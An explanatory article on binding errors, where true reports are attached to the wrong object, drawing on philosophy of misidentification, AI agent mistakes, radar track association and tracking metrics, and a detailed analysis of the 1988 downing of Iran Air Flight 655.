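# Correct AI outputs attached to the wrong object

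## How a true report can lead to a mistake about the wrong thing

A binding error happens when someone connects information to the wrong object. The information may be correct. For example, a programmer reads "all tests pass" and releases this morning's version of a program, which nobody has tested. The tests did pass, but they ran on yesterday's version. Rechecking the test results would not help, because they are true.

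Pilots, nurses and naval officers have all made this kind of mistake, and many of the best-documented cases involve radars, radios and patient-record systems rather than AI. The same mistake can happen with AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps by calling tools such as search, email or a database. An agent may work with dozens of files and accounts in a single job and summarize the result in two lines. The reader then has to work out which file or account each line refers to.

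### The parts of a report

A complete report has an identifier, a property and a time, as in "Build 412 passed all tests at 16:05 on Tuesday". The identifier, here "build 412", is the name or number that picks out a thing. That thing is the referent, and binding is the reader's step from the identifier to the referent. "All tests pass" contains only the property, so the reader fills in the rest from whatever is on the screen or in mind.

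Philosophers call this mistake misidentification. Wright (2012), in *Reflections on François Recanati's 'Immunity to error through misidentification'*, divides a thought of the form "a is F" into a concept for the subject and a concept for what the thinker says about it, and a thinker can misapply either one. McGlynn (2020), in *Immunity to wh-misidentification*, describes the mistake about the subject, loosely following the philosopher James Pryor. A person has good grounds to believe that some object b is F, wrongly accepts that a is the same thing as b, and so concludes that a is F. In the software case, b is yesterday's build, a is this morning's, and F is passing the tests. The evidence that yesterday's build passed is still good, but the belief that this morning's build is the same one is false.

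This mistake is possible because a report is separate from the thing it describes. An engineer who sees water running out of a pipe can hardly be wrong about which pipe is leaking, because she sees the leak and the pipe together, but one who reads "pipe 14 is leaking" still has to find pipe 14. The philosopher Simon Prosser makes a similar point, according to *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book of essays on the subject. In Prosser's account, misidentification happens when the information comes from one object and the thinker is talking about another. A thinker can avoid it when the same perception both supports the property and picks out the object.

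### Why accuracy scores miss it

A report can be true or false, and a reader can attach it to the right or wrong object, so there are four possible outcomes. This table uses invented counts for 10,000 reports, assuming that 99% are true, that readers attach 97% to the right object, and that the two kinds of failure are independent.

| | Binding right | Binding wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Report true | The reader learns something true about the right object (9,603) | True report, wrong object (297) |
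| Report false | Ordinary false report (97) | Both steps fail (3) |

Something goes wrong in 397 cases, about 4% of the total, and the report was true in three quarters of them. An evaluator who compares each report with the facts will count the whole top row as a success, including the 297 misattached reports, and arrive at a score of 99%.

The assumption of independence matters little here. If every false report also went to the wrong object, 300 cases would fail, 200 of them with true reports. If the two errors never coincided, 400 would fail, 300 of them with true reports. The choice of which error to reduce matters more. Cutting the rate of false reports tenfold, to 0.1%, would reduce failures only from 397 to about 310, whereas cutting binding errors from 3% to 1% would reduce them to 199. Real rates vary widely between settings, and working on binding is the better choice only where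 binding errors are more common than false reports.

A misattached conclusion can still be true. In McGlynn's example, someone sees a woman looking at a barn, mistakes her for Lisa, and concludes that Lisa sees a barn. Lisa is somewhere else but happens to be looking at a barn too, so the conclusion is true by luck. "Binding wrong" in the table therefore means that the reader's conclusion has lost its support, and how often it is also false depends on how common the property is. Suppose that nine builds in ten pass their tests, and that the build the reader has in mind is no different from the rest. Then about 267 of the 297 misattached "pass" reports still lead to a true belief. If only one object in ten had the reported property, about 267 would lead to a false belief. Luck also hides the problem, because a team whose builds nearly always pass could misread its test reports for months before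 anything broke.

### Errors that look similar

A false report is a failure of the source, and a better source fixes it. Misclassification is one kind, as when a scanner examines the right lump but labels it malignant when it is benign. A binding error on a true report is the reverse, because the property is right but is attached to the wrong object.

Over-reliance on automation is easy to confuse with binding errors, because both involve a person trusting a machine and making a mistake. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition of over-reliance: adopting a system's output when that output is wrong, or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. Its example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code that contains security holes. The programmer who released the untested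 build, by contrast, was right to believe the test results, so more scepticism about them would not have helped.

Studies of reliance can miss this mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that researchers often assess reliance by checking separately how people respond to good outputs and to bad ones. Someone who accepts a true report and then applies it to the wrong file would pass such a test. Some studies compare how well a person does with the machine's help to how well they do alone, which would detect the damage but not its cause. The mistake overlaps with misplaced reliance in one case, when a person lets a machine choose the object and never checks the choice, because they may be delegating something they should not.

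Psychologists have long studied cases where someone performs the right action on the wrong object, as distinct from a wrong action on the right object, such as deleting a build that one meant to release. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from Norman's own collection, in which people did something they had not intended. Some were what Norman called description errors, where the person's intention is fine but too loosely specified, so a similar object also fits it. One person put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size. Another picked up a companion's bread and noticed only after biting into it. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) uses the shorter phrase "the right action on the wrong object".

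Norman's account covers only part of this subject, because a slip is by definition an unintended action, and Norman expressly set aside errors in goals and decisions. The programmer meant to release the build that went out but had a mistaken belief about it. So some binding errors are slips and others are sincere misreadings, which are probably harder to catch. Norman argued that people detect a slip when they notice that what happened differs from what they expected. The bread-eater met such a difference at the first bite, but a misreader may not meet one for a long time, because the action goes as planned.

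Norman's evidence consists of anecdotes, none of them about AI, and most of the errors could be recorded only if someone noticed them. The anecdotes are good evidence that such errors exist and fall into kinds, but they can't show how often the errors occur.

### Who does the binding

In the cases so far, a person has read a machine's report. The roles can also be reversed, with a machine attaching a person's words to the wrong thing. For example, when a person asks an agent to email Alex, the agent may write to a different Alex. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) describes this failure as "right tool, wrong target".

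An agent acting on the wrong account and a person misreading a true report are worth distinguishing because they leave different evidence. In the first case, the agent's log records the account number, so an investigator can compare it with the account the user meant. In the second, the log is correct, and the error is only in the person's head until a later action reveals it.

A true report about the wrong object can lead its reader to make a mistake. Suppose a manager asks an agent whether Alex's refund has gone through. The agent opens the account of another customer called Alex, finds a refund there, and replies "Yes, the refund has cleared." That is true of the account it opened, but the manager reasonably applies it to the Alex in the question. The agent made the original error, and the manager has a chance of catching it only if the reply includes an account number or a surname.

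### How a binding breaks

A true report can be applied to the wrong thing when a system reuses an identifier. A computer's operating system gives every running program, or process, a number, and may give the same number to a new process once the first one ends. The Linux manual's *pidfd_send_signal(2)* explains that a program that sends a signal to a process by number may therefore reach the wrong one. Linux offers a different kind of handle, which stays tied to one process, to avoid this. Accounts of how a US warship shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 also mention a reused track number, the label a ship's combat system gives to a moving object.

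Two similar names can cause the same mistake even when neither is reused. *Radio Communications Phraseology and Techniques*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for pilots, describes a hypothetical case in which several aircraft circle at different heights while they wait to land. A controller clears the lowest one to approach, but an aircraft at the top with a similar call sign answers instead, giving only the last two or three numbers. Unless the crew at the bottom hears this and intervenes, neither the controller nor the pilot who answered has any reason to suspect that the wrong aircraft is acting on a valid clearance. The FAA's examples of confusable call signs include Cessna 6132F and Cherokee 7732F, which share their last three characters.

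A person can also shift attention to a different object while still holding correct information about the first. For example, someone with two customer files open reads a balance in one, answers the phone, and then types the balance into the other. Written messages can lead to a similar mistake. Clark and Brennan (1991) point out in *Grounding in Communication* that any number of unrelated messages may come between an email and its reply, so the recipient has to remember what the reply is answering, even when the subject line is filled in.

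Identifiers can also go stale. "The latest version" may refer to one file when a report is written and another by the time somebody reads it. In Clark and Marshall's example, Ann learns from the early edition of a newspaper which film is on that night and later asks Bob whether he has seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight". If the cinema has changed its programme and Bob knows it, he and Ann will take those words to mean different films. Unlike a reused number, which a system has reassigned to a new object, a stale description changes its referent because the world has changed. Words like "latest" or "current" give the reader no protection against this, but a report that states its time gives some.

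Finally, a description may fit several things from the start, or the report may not identify anything in particular. Pryor's example, which McGlynn discusses, is a person who smells skunk in the garden, sees several animals there, and settles on the smallest. There are skunks in the garden, but that animal is not one of them. Similarly, when an alarm sounds in a room full of identical monitors, a nurse knows that some patient needs help but has to find out which one. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a separate kind of misidentification. Pryor and McGlynn hold that it is, because the person never had a belief about a particular skunk to transfer to another animal. Annalisa Coliva replies that the person still relies on a false belief that the animal they picked is the one causing the smell. The dispute probably matters little to someone who designs alarms, since on either view the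 signal did not identify its source.

### How speakers check that they mean the same thing

People face most of these hazards in ordinary conversation and usually cope. They do so through what the psychologist Herbert Clark and his coauthor Brennan call grounding, in which the speaker and listener keep working at an utterance until both believe the listener has understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. People have special techniques for picking out an object. A listener may offer another description ("Joe Wright you mean?") or point. A speaker may name the object and wait for an "okay" before going on, or say an uncertain name with a rising tone to invite the listener to confirm or correct it.

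In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated back the telephone number they were given more than 70% of the time. This catches a misheard digit, but it doesn't help a customer who has correctly taken down the number of the wrong J. Smith.

A written report gives the reader little chance to settle with the writer what a phrase refers to. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) contrast conversation with what they call the literary model, in which a speaker refers to things as if writing to a distant reader, so each phrase must identify its object without the listener's help. They thought this model described talk poorly, but it describes a test log or an automatic status message fairly well. A chat with an agent falls between the two, since the reader can ask "which build?", but will do so only if they have some doubt.

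Listeners often don't doubt that they have understood a reference, and conversation doesn't always reveal when they are wrong. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs observe that listeners normally accept a reference just by carrying on, and that a listener who has misunderstood without realising it will carry on too. Someone who replies "Great, release it" is carrying on in this way, without naming the build. "Great, releasing build 413" would have exposed the mistake to anyone who knew that the tests ran on 412.

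Air traffic control requires this sort of answer. The FAA's *General Control*, a chapter of its instructions to controllers, tells them to make sure pilots give a call sign or registration number whenever they read back a clearance. The rule only works if the pilot repeats the part of the call sign that differs between the aircraft. In the FAA's example, the pilot at the top of the stack answered with part of a call sign, but it was too short to tell the two aircraft apart. A pilot in any doubt is supposed to say "verify clearance for", followed by the complete call sign.

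## How tracking systems decide which reading belongs to which object

A basic radar measures where aircraft are but not which aircraft they are. Every few seconds it produces a new set of positions, and a computer has to decide which position belongs to which aircraft. Engineers call this the data association problem. It is a form of binding that happens in the computer before anyone reads a report. The radar methods in this section are conventional statistics rather than AI, but camera systems use many of the same methods, typically after a neural network has found the people or vehicles in each frame.

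The computer keeps a track for each object, a running record built from successive readings. Adding a new reading to the right track is easy when there is only one object and hardly any false readings, as *State Estimation* (2026) points out. When several objects are close together, the computer can add a correct reading to the wrong track.

### From reading to track

The tracker first predicts where each object should be by now. In the simplest model, an aircraft keeps its last speed and direction. The tracker also estimates how far off that prediction might be, and this uncertainty grows with the time since the last reading.

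Next the system draws a region, called a gate, around each prediction and ignores any reading outside it. This saves computation and rules out absurd pairings. Gating works less well when aircraft turn, because a gate wide enough to include an aircraft after a sharp turn will also include its neighbours. *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015) describes following a manoeuvring target as "fundamentally at odds" with data association.

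The tracker then scores each pairing that remains. A gap of 300 metres means little for a track with no reading in the past minute and a lot for one with a reading a second ago, so the usual score takes uncertainty into account. It is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ)

Here z is the reading, ẑ is the predicted reading, and S is a covariance matrix that combines the prediction's uncertainty with the sensor's. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, with standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to (distance/σ)². *MOTLEE* (2023), a tracking system for teams of robots, also uses this score for its gate and rejects any pairing that scores above a threshold. For positions in two dimensions, a threshold of 9.21 lets through 99% of an object's own readings, according to the trade glossary RF Essentials.

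The score works poorly when some tracks are much less certain than others. Suppose a reading lies 100 metres from the prediction of a precise track (σ = 50 metres) and 300 metres from that of a vague one (σ = 300 metres). The scores are 4 and 1, so the reading goes to the vague track, although that track's prediction is three times as far away. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) derives a different score from probabilities to deal with this.

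Finally, the tracker assigns readings to tracks. Global nearest neighbour assignment finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total score, which prevents two tracks from taking the same reading, as could happen if each took its nearest. A leftover reading may start a new track. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the method as fast and effective in fairly unambiguous scenes, but says it produces only one pairing even when several are plausible.

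### Two aircraft that swap labels

Suppose two aircraft fly east side by side, at different heights that the radar does not measure, so only their distance north of a reference line matters. Over ten seconds they converge, with aircraft A moving from 0 metres to 400 and aircraft B from 1,200 metres to 800. After another ten seconds, the radar returns readings at 400 and 800 metres. All the readings are exact, but the predicted positions have a standard deviation of 400 metres because either aircraft may turn.

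The aircraft may have flown straight and crossed paths, which would put A at 800 and B at 400. Or each may have turned due east just after the previous reading, which would put A at 400 and B at 800. (The example treats turns as instantaneous.) The radar returns the same two readings in both cases.

A tracker that compares each reading with the tracks' last positions, without making predictions, assigns the 400-metre reading to track A, because that was A's last position. A tracker that makes predictions puts A at 800 metres and B at 400, which match the two readings exactly. Assigning the readings this way gives a total score of 0, while swapping them gives (400/400)² + (400/400)² = 2. Gating rules out neither assignment, because no single pair of track and reading scores above 1.

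| Method | Reading that track A receives | If the aircraft crossed | If they turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to last position | 400 m | Labels swap | Correct |
| Nearest to prediction | 800 m | Correct | Labels swap |

The swap also persists at the next reading. If the aircraft crossed and the tracker used last positions, A is now at 1,200 metres and B is at 0. Track A was last at 400, which is closer to 0, so it stays with aircraft B. If the aircraft turned and the tracker used predictions, it predicts track A at 1,200 and track B at 0, while the readings are still 400 and 800. Keeping the swap scores 2 and undoing it scores 8, so the tracker keeps the swap because the lower score is the better match. Ten seconds later, the swapped tracks predict both positions perfectly.

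While two tracks' labels are swapped, each track still sits exactly on top of an aircraft, so comparing the tracks' positions with the real ones would reveal no error. The patent *Air traffic control system* explains that crossing targets can often swap labels if nothing distinguishes them, and that a large crossing region can lead to "permanent label swapping". A code from each aircraft's transponder usually distinguishes them, but the patent mentions aircraft that send identical codes.

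### Keeping the choice open

Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) calculates the probability of every consistent way to pair readings with tracks, then updates each track with a weighted average of the readings that might belong to it, rather than choosing a single reading. It has to consider all the tracks together. An earlier version treated each track separately, and *PKF* (2024) explains that several tracks could then follow the same object.

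If the errors in the example are normally distributed and no readings are missed or false, the two pairings have relative likelihoods of 1 and e⁻¹ (about 0.37), which gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. JPDA therefore puts track A at 0.73 × 800 + 0.27 × 400, or about 692 metres, and track B at about 508. The tracks are less than 200 metres apart, although the aircraft are 400 metres apart, and neither track is within 100 metres of an aircraft. Engineers call this coalescence. JPDA avoids committing to an identity, but its position estimates are less accurate as a result.

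Multiple hypothesis tracking postpones the decision instead. It keeps several complete histories, each with its own set of tracks, and drops the unlikely ones as more readings arrive. Suppose the aircraft turned, so the next readings are again 400 and 800 metres. In one history the aircraft crossed and then turned, and in another they turned before crossing. Each now has a total score of 2, so crossing has lost its clear lead and the two histories are tied. Positions alone can't break the tie, but a later transponder reply could, because the system still has both histories. A global nearest neighbour tracker would already have discarded the correct one.

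These methods need more computation. The number of possible histories grows so fast that no practical system can keep them all, and a system that drops the true history early can still swap two objects' identities.

### Measuring identity errors

Researchers usually test camera trackers on videos in which people have marked the true position and identity of every object. *HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of error. A detection error is a missed object or a detection of something that isn't there, and a localisation error is a position that is slightly off. An association error gives two objects the same identity, or gives one object two identities.

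The simplest measure of association is the identity switch. It occurs when an object's track number differs from the one it had the last time the tracker found it. MOTA, a widely used overall score, adds these switches to the detection errors:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) / (number of true positions)

IDF1 concentrates on identity. It pairs each object with at most one track for the whole video and counts the positions on which they agree (IDTP), the object's remaining positions (IDFN) and the track's remaining positions (IDFP):

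IDF1 = IDTP / (IDTP + ½ IDFN + ½ IDFP)

Luiten and colleagues introduced HOTA, the geometric mean of a detection score and an association score, averaged over a range of thresholds for how closely positions must match. For each correct detection, the association score measures how much the track and the object's true path overlap across the whole video.

These scores differ greatly when two objects swap labels. Suppose two aircraft each have 100 exact readings. In one case, the tracker swaps their labels halfway through and never swaps them back. In the other, it corrects the swap at the next reading.

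| Measure | Permanent swap | Swap lasting one reading |
|---|---|---|
| Position accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Identity switches | 2 | 4 |
| MOTA | 99% | 98% |
| IDF1 | 50% | 99% |
| HOTA | 58% | 99% |

MOTA barely registers the permanent swap. It even ranks the brief one as worse, because correcting a swap counts as two more switches.

*FC-Track* (Ju, Zhao and Namiki, 2026) shows the same divergence in a comparison of nine trackers on MOT20, a set of videos of dense crowds. UTM had the highest MOTA, 78.2, but made 1,228 identity switches. SUSHI had the lowest MOTA, 74.3, and made the fewest switches, 706. A tracker that finds fewer people has fewer chances to mix them up, which may explain part of the gap. But SUSHI also scored higher on IDF1, which penalises missed people, with 79.8 to UTM's 76.9.

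Ju and colleagues also measured how long each wrong identity lasted on another set of videos, MOT17. Their tracker adds a step that looks for swaps after people overlap and tries to undo them. It made 308 switches, compared with 236 for the tracker it was built on, but their average duration fell from 22.9 frames to 18.3. The number of switches lasting more than 10 frames rose slightly, from 87 to 91, but their share fell from 37% to 30% because the new tracker made more short switches. The number of positions with the right identity increased only from 42,144 to 42,305.

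Near-identical objects are especially hard to match. *VLA-ReID* (2026), which deals with such objects, emphasises IDF1 and association scores because detection errors often dominate MOTA. In one frame with 33 detections, the correct match ranked fifth until the method discounted the features the objects shared.

### When several sensors share one picture

Two ships may each have a track of the same aircraft. Track correlation is the decision that both tracks describe one object. In *Considerations for multiple hypothesis correlation on tactical platforms*, Thomas and Turpen (2013) explain that track correlation differs from matching a reading to a track because the system receives only the other sensor's track updates, without the measurements behind them.

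A tracking system can show one aircraft as two if it fails to connect the aircraft's tracks, or merge different aircraft into one if it connects tracks that don't belong together. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. *Track Correlation*, a page from a Navtech Radar manual, warns that narrower settings make it harder for tracks to correlate, while wider ones make unrelated tracks more likely to correlate. It also says that the radars must be aligned very accurately. If one radar's bearing is off by one degree, an aircraft 100 kilometres away appears about 1.7 kilometres from its true position.

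Military units share track numbers so that people on different ships can talk about the same object. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000) describes how this works on Link 16, a US and NATO data network. Some ships pass tracks between Link 16 and an older network, so reports of one aircraft could reach a display by two routes and make it appear twice. To prevent this, the forwarding ship must match incoming tracks with its own and report only those for which it has the better data.

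A shared track number can still change. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), a US military document on measuring the quality of a shared air picture, lists several reasons: a system may lose a track and pick it up again under a new number, two objects may swap tracks, or the system may remove a duplicate track. Removing a duplicate makes the display clearer, but it can leave someone with a number that no longer refers to the aircraft they have in mind. The combat system on the USS Vincennes automatically renumbered a track before the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

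Civil systems have had related problems. *Airborne TIS-B to TIS-B track correlation for reduction of Cockpit Display shadows* (Lascara and Eftekari, 2012) describes a broadcast service that sends pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. When an aircraft crossed from one service area to another, its track identifier could change. Under the standards of the time, a cockpit display could then have shown several symbols for one aircraft.

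The SIAP System Engineering Task Force measures these failures separately from position accuracy. It counts the tracks per tracked object, which should be one, and how often an object's track number changes, and it measures the longest time an object keeps the same number. Position accuracy still affects identity, because less accurate positions make it easier for aircraft flying close together to swap track numbers.

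### How a person inherits a swap

When an operator marks track A as friendly after speaking to its pilot, the system stores that mark, along with the position, under the track's number. If the system then swaps the tracks of aircraft A and B, the "friendly" mark moves to aircraft B. When the operator asks for track A's speed, the display gives the correct speed of aircraft B. Rereading the label won't reveal the error, because the label itself is on the wrong aircraft. If the system instead renumbers a track, the display is right, and the operator goes wrong only by using the old number from memory or a note, so checking the current label would catch the mistake.

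Swapping two objects' labels harms only people who use the labels. Luiten and colleagues make a similar point about choosing evaluation measures. A driver-assistance system has to detect every pedestrian but may have less need to track which is which, while someone analysing a football match needs to know which player is which throughout.

The crossing example shows that a machine can swap two identities even when every reading is exact, and the video tests measure how often particular trackers do so. Neither includes a person reading the display. An operator might notice a swap that the tracker missed, for instance because a pilot reports a position by radio that doesn't match the label. An operator might also read the wrong line of a correctly labeled display, and a tracker's identity score doesn't measure how often that happens. Although the SIAP System Engineering Task Force says that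 a purpose of the shared picture is "correct and consistent understanding between participants", it measures the data that each system could display, not what the operators understood.

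## The downing of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Iran Air Flight 655 was climbing normally on its way from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and several of them thought it was diving towards the ship.

Two binding errors may have contributed. In the first, a crew member attributed a radio signal to the airliner that probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. In the second, by the captain's account, he asked about the airliner using a track number that by then belonged to another aircraft, and the answer he got was correct for that other aircraft. The evidence is good for the first error and mixed for the second. Neither error involved AI. Aegis, the ship's combat system, linked a radar to conventional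 computers that kept tracks and shared them with other ships.

Most of the evidence comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The ship's tapes recorded the radar's measurements second by second, including the airliner's position and altitude. They also recorded which buttons the crew pressed at most consoles, though not at those of the captain and two of his senior officers. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis on the case, notes that nobody recorded the internal voice circuit that carried reports to the captain. Evidence of what people said about the airliner therefore has to come from memory.

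### From take-off to impact

Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats since 10:13 local time. Bandar Abbas was both a civil and a military airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there. US ships had standing orders to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Flight 655 was due to leave at 9:50 but took off at 10:17. This table covers the flight from takeoff, with distances in nautical miles.

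| Time | Airliner's distance and altitude | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Vincennes detects the airliner and numbers it 4474. |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The frigate USS Sides reports the same aircraft as 4131. The computers on Vincennes match the two tracks, adopt 4131 and drop 4474. |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Vincennes sends its first radio warning. |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | A crew member reports a signal used by Iranian F-14s. |
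| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The British ship HMS Manchester joins the data network and reports a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman as 4474. |
| 10:22 | 25 to 20 miles, 8,400 to 10,000 feet | A console on Vincennes selects 4474 for five seconds. The captain holds fire as the airliner passes 20 miles. |
| 10:23 | 16 to 14 miles, 11,230 to 12,000 feet | A crew member calls out the airliner's distance whenever the voice circuit is free. |
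| 10:24 | 12 to 8 miles, 12,370 to 13,500 feet | The captain turns the firing key at 10:24:05. The first missile hits at 10:24:43. |

The airliner climbed throughout. At about 10:20, a gun jammed on Vincennes, and the hard turn needed to aim the other one threw books and loose equipment around the control room. The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats. He didn't usually read aircraft data from his own console, because he thought his operators were better trained to do it, so he relied on what they told him.

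At 10:21 one officer jumped up and told Captain Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. According to General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision once the aircraft was approaching ten miles.

### The signal from the airport

Aircraft carry transponders, which answer an electronic challenge with a code. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, but Mode II is military. The US Navy associated one Mode II code, 1100, with Iranian F-14s. The tapes show that Flight 655 answered only in Mode III, with the code 6760, from take-off until the missiles struck.

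At 10:20, however, the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100 and reported a possible F-14. He was using a separate unit that challenges aircraft and displays replies from a chosen distance, called the read gate. He had set the gate on the area around Bandar Abbas and selected the airliner as it took off. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry found that he kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The gate did not automatically follow the selected track, so it stayed near the airport as the airliner moved towards the ship. The unit would therefore have displayed a reply from a military aircraft parked at the airport while the supervisor believed he was challenging the airliner.

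Such a reply could have reached the ship from unusually far away because layers of air near the sea were bending radio waves that day. Nobody identified the aircraft that sent it. The investigators thought it could have been a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14, and Crist considered a source on the ground plausible but impossible to verify. In *The Fog of War*, Samuel Cox (2018), then director of the US Navy's history office, considers an F-14 on the ground most likely.

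If they are right, the signal correctly indicated a military aircraft, but the supervisor attached it to the wrong aircraft. The ship's main computers stored each reply under a particular track and held no Mode II reply for the airliner, but the supervisor's unit could display a reply that the computers had not matched to any track.

The tactical information coordinator, who passed reports about aircraft to the rest of the team, checked the identification by challenging the airliner again and received only a Mode III reply. The reply was correct and came from the airliner, but it didn't rule out an F-14, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. In the same minute, another crew member wrongly tagged the airliner's track as an F-14 on the large displays in front of the captain, where anyone looking would see it.

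The supervisor had also looked for the flight in the airline timetable but, according to Dotterway, ruled out Flight 655 because it was 27 minutes late. Cox also blames the darkness in the control room and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai. The timetable listed the right flight, but the crew did not connect that entry with the aircraft on their screens.

The inquiry's reviewers disagreed about how much the F-14 report mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it was not a critical error, because without it the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crist thought it mattered more, because it convinced the air defence team from then on that they were facing an F-14. His point seems important even if Crowe is right about the captain's duty, since people who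 are certain that an attack is coming may interpret later information differently.

The inquiry also concluded that radio warnings like these did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the ship was calling. On the civil emergency frequency, the ship addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave its course, speed and usually its altitude. On the military frequency, it addressed an "Iranian F-14" at 10:22. Clearer wording might not have saved Flight 655, however, because its pilot was busy talking to air traffic controllers and probably wasn't listening to the emergency frequency.

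### One number, two aircraft

The computers on Vincennes correctly connected tracks 4474 and 4131, because both described the airliner. According to Rogers, whom Dotterway interviewed in 1991 and 1992, the system changed the airliner's track number automatically and had no way of alerting operators to the change. The computers also kept an internal number for the airliner that stayed the same from detection to impact, but operators couldn't see it.

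In Rogers's account, another US ship, USS Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, happened to give the number 4474 to an A-6, a US Navy attack aircraft. The network was supposed to prevent such clashes by giving each ship its own block of numbers, and 4474 was in Vincennes's block. When HMS Manchester joined the network used by Vincennes, it brought the A-6's track with it. Cox says instead that the computer reassigned the number. The tapes confirm that Manchester sent a track numbered 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft 100 to 120 miles to the south-east, but they don't show how that aircraft got the number.

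Rogers says that when the airliner came within 20 miles, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator could look up an aircraft by moving a cursor to its symbol or by typing its number. Pointing at the symbol would have brought up the airliner whatever its number was. In Rogers's account, an operator typed 4474 and got the A-6, which was descending. The reply was that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

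On this account, nobody gave false information. Rogers meant the airliner, the computer returned the aircraft that currently had the number, and the operator read the display correctly. The answer didn't include a distance or a bearing, either of which would have shown that it was about a different aircraft.

Cox presents this exchange as fact and describes the reply as "true, but for the wrong aircraft". His listed sources are a history by David Crist and the official inquiry, but the inquiry's published timeline includes neither Rogers's question nor the reply. *The Vicennes incident*, an article Roberts and Dotterway wrote more than five years after the shootdown, more cautiously calls the confusion of track numbers "one possible explanation".

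### Other explanations for the reported descent

The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry favoured a psychological explanation, mainly concerning the tactical information coordinator, whom Crist identified as the primary source of the descent reports. The inquiry suggested that after hearing about the Mode II signal, he became convinced that he was watching an F-14 attack and unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit that belief. It called this "scenario fulfillment". Crist noted that the coordinator's own display would have shown the altitude rising.

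This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Fogarty asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist because the witnesses' memories differed so much from the tapes, but they arrived after the hearings had ended. The inquiry said only that stress and distortion "may have played a major role". Crowe called the misreading of altitude the most puzzling mistake. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe pointed out that they may not have reached that view independently.

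A simpler possibility is that people confused distance with altitude. The inquiry suggested that the coordinator might have called out only distances, which others heard as altitudes, or that he might have swapped the two numbers when reading his display. The figures he remembered fit this explanation well. He recalled an altitude of 11,000 feet at 15 miles, which was about right, and no change until 11 miles. He then remembered reporting a descent, to 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile.

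Someone who began reading miles as thousands of feet at 11 miles would get exactly this result. The first wrong reading, 11,000 feet, would match the last altitude he remembered, so he would have no reason to notice the mistake. The readings would then drop by 1,000 feet with every mile, to 10,000 and then 9,000. The airliner was actually at about 12,950 feet when it was 10 miles away. The match doesn't prove that the coordinator confused the numbers, but it shows one way a climbing aircraft could have appeared to be descending. If he did confuse them, it may have been partly because he expected a dive.

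The inquiry had another explanation for some of the lower altitudes witnesses remembered. The ship's air controller supervisor recalled 7,800 feet at a distance of six miles. The inquiry concluded that this was the airliner's real altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the plane fell towards the sea. If so, the supervisor remembered the aircraft's altitude correctly but assigned it to the wrong moment. Other crew members remembered 7,800 feet from before the missiles were launched, and they may have made the same mistake.

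### Testing the track number account

The strongest evidence for Rogers's account is a five-second entry on the tapes. At 10:22, an operator at the console labelled FC-1 selected track 4474, and the display showed an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. Rogers remembered hearing 12,000 feet and 459 knots at about that moment. The airliner was then at 8,400 to 10,000 feet and flying at about 360 knots. The ship had stopped using the number 4474 for the airliner four minutes earlier, so the selection needs some explanation. A natural explanation is that the operator was answering Rogers's question, but the operator may simply have been looking at a new friendly track.

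Some of the crew's memories also fit this explanation. Two people recalled the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, but its recorded speed never exceeded 385 knots. Another operator recalled an altitude of 12,000 feet when the airliner was 25 miles away and actually at 8,400 feet. He said it began to descend when it was between 25 and 20 miles away, and that he announced this over a voice circuit without giving a track number. Anyone who heard him would probably have assumed he meant the supposed F-14.

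These matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the figures had circulated. Vincennes sent a message that evening describing a descending aircraft at 7,800 feet and 445 knots. The hearings began ten days later, so the message or other witnesses may have influenced those who gave similar figures. Rogers told Dotterway his story years after the inquiry published the reading from FC-1, so he could have known about it.

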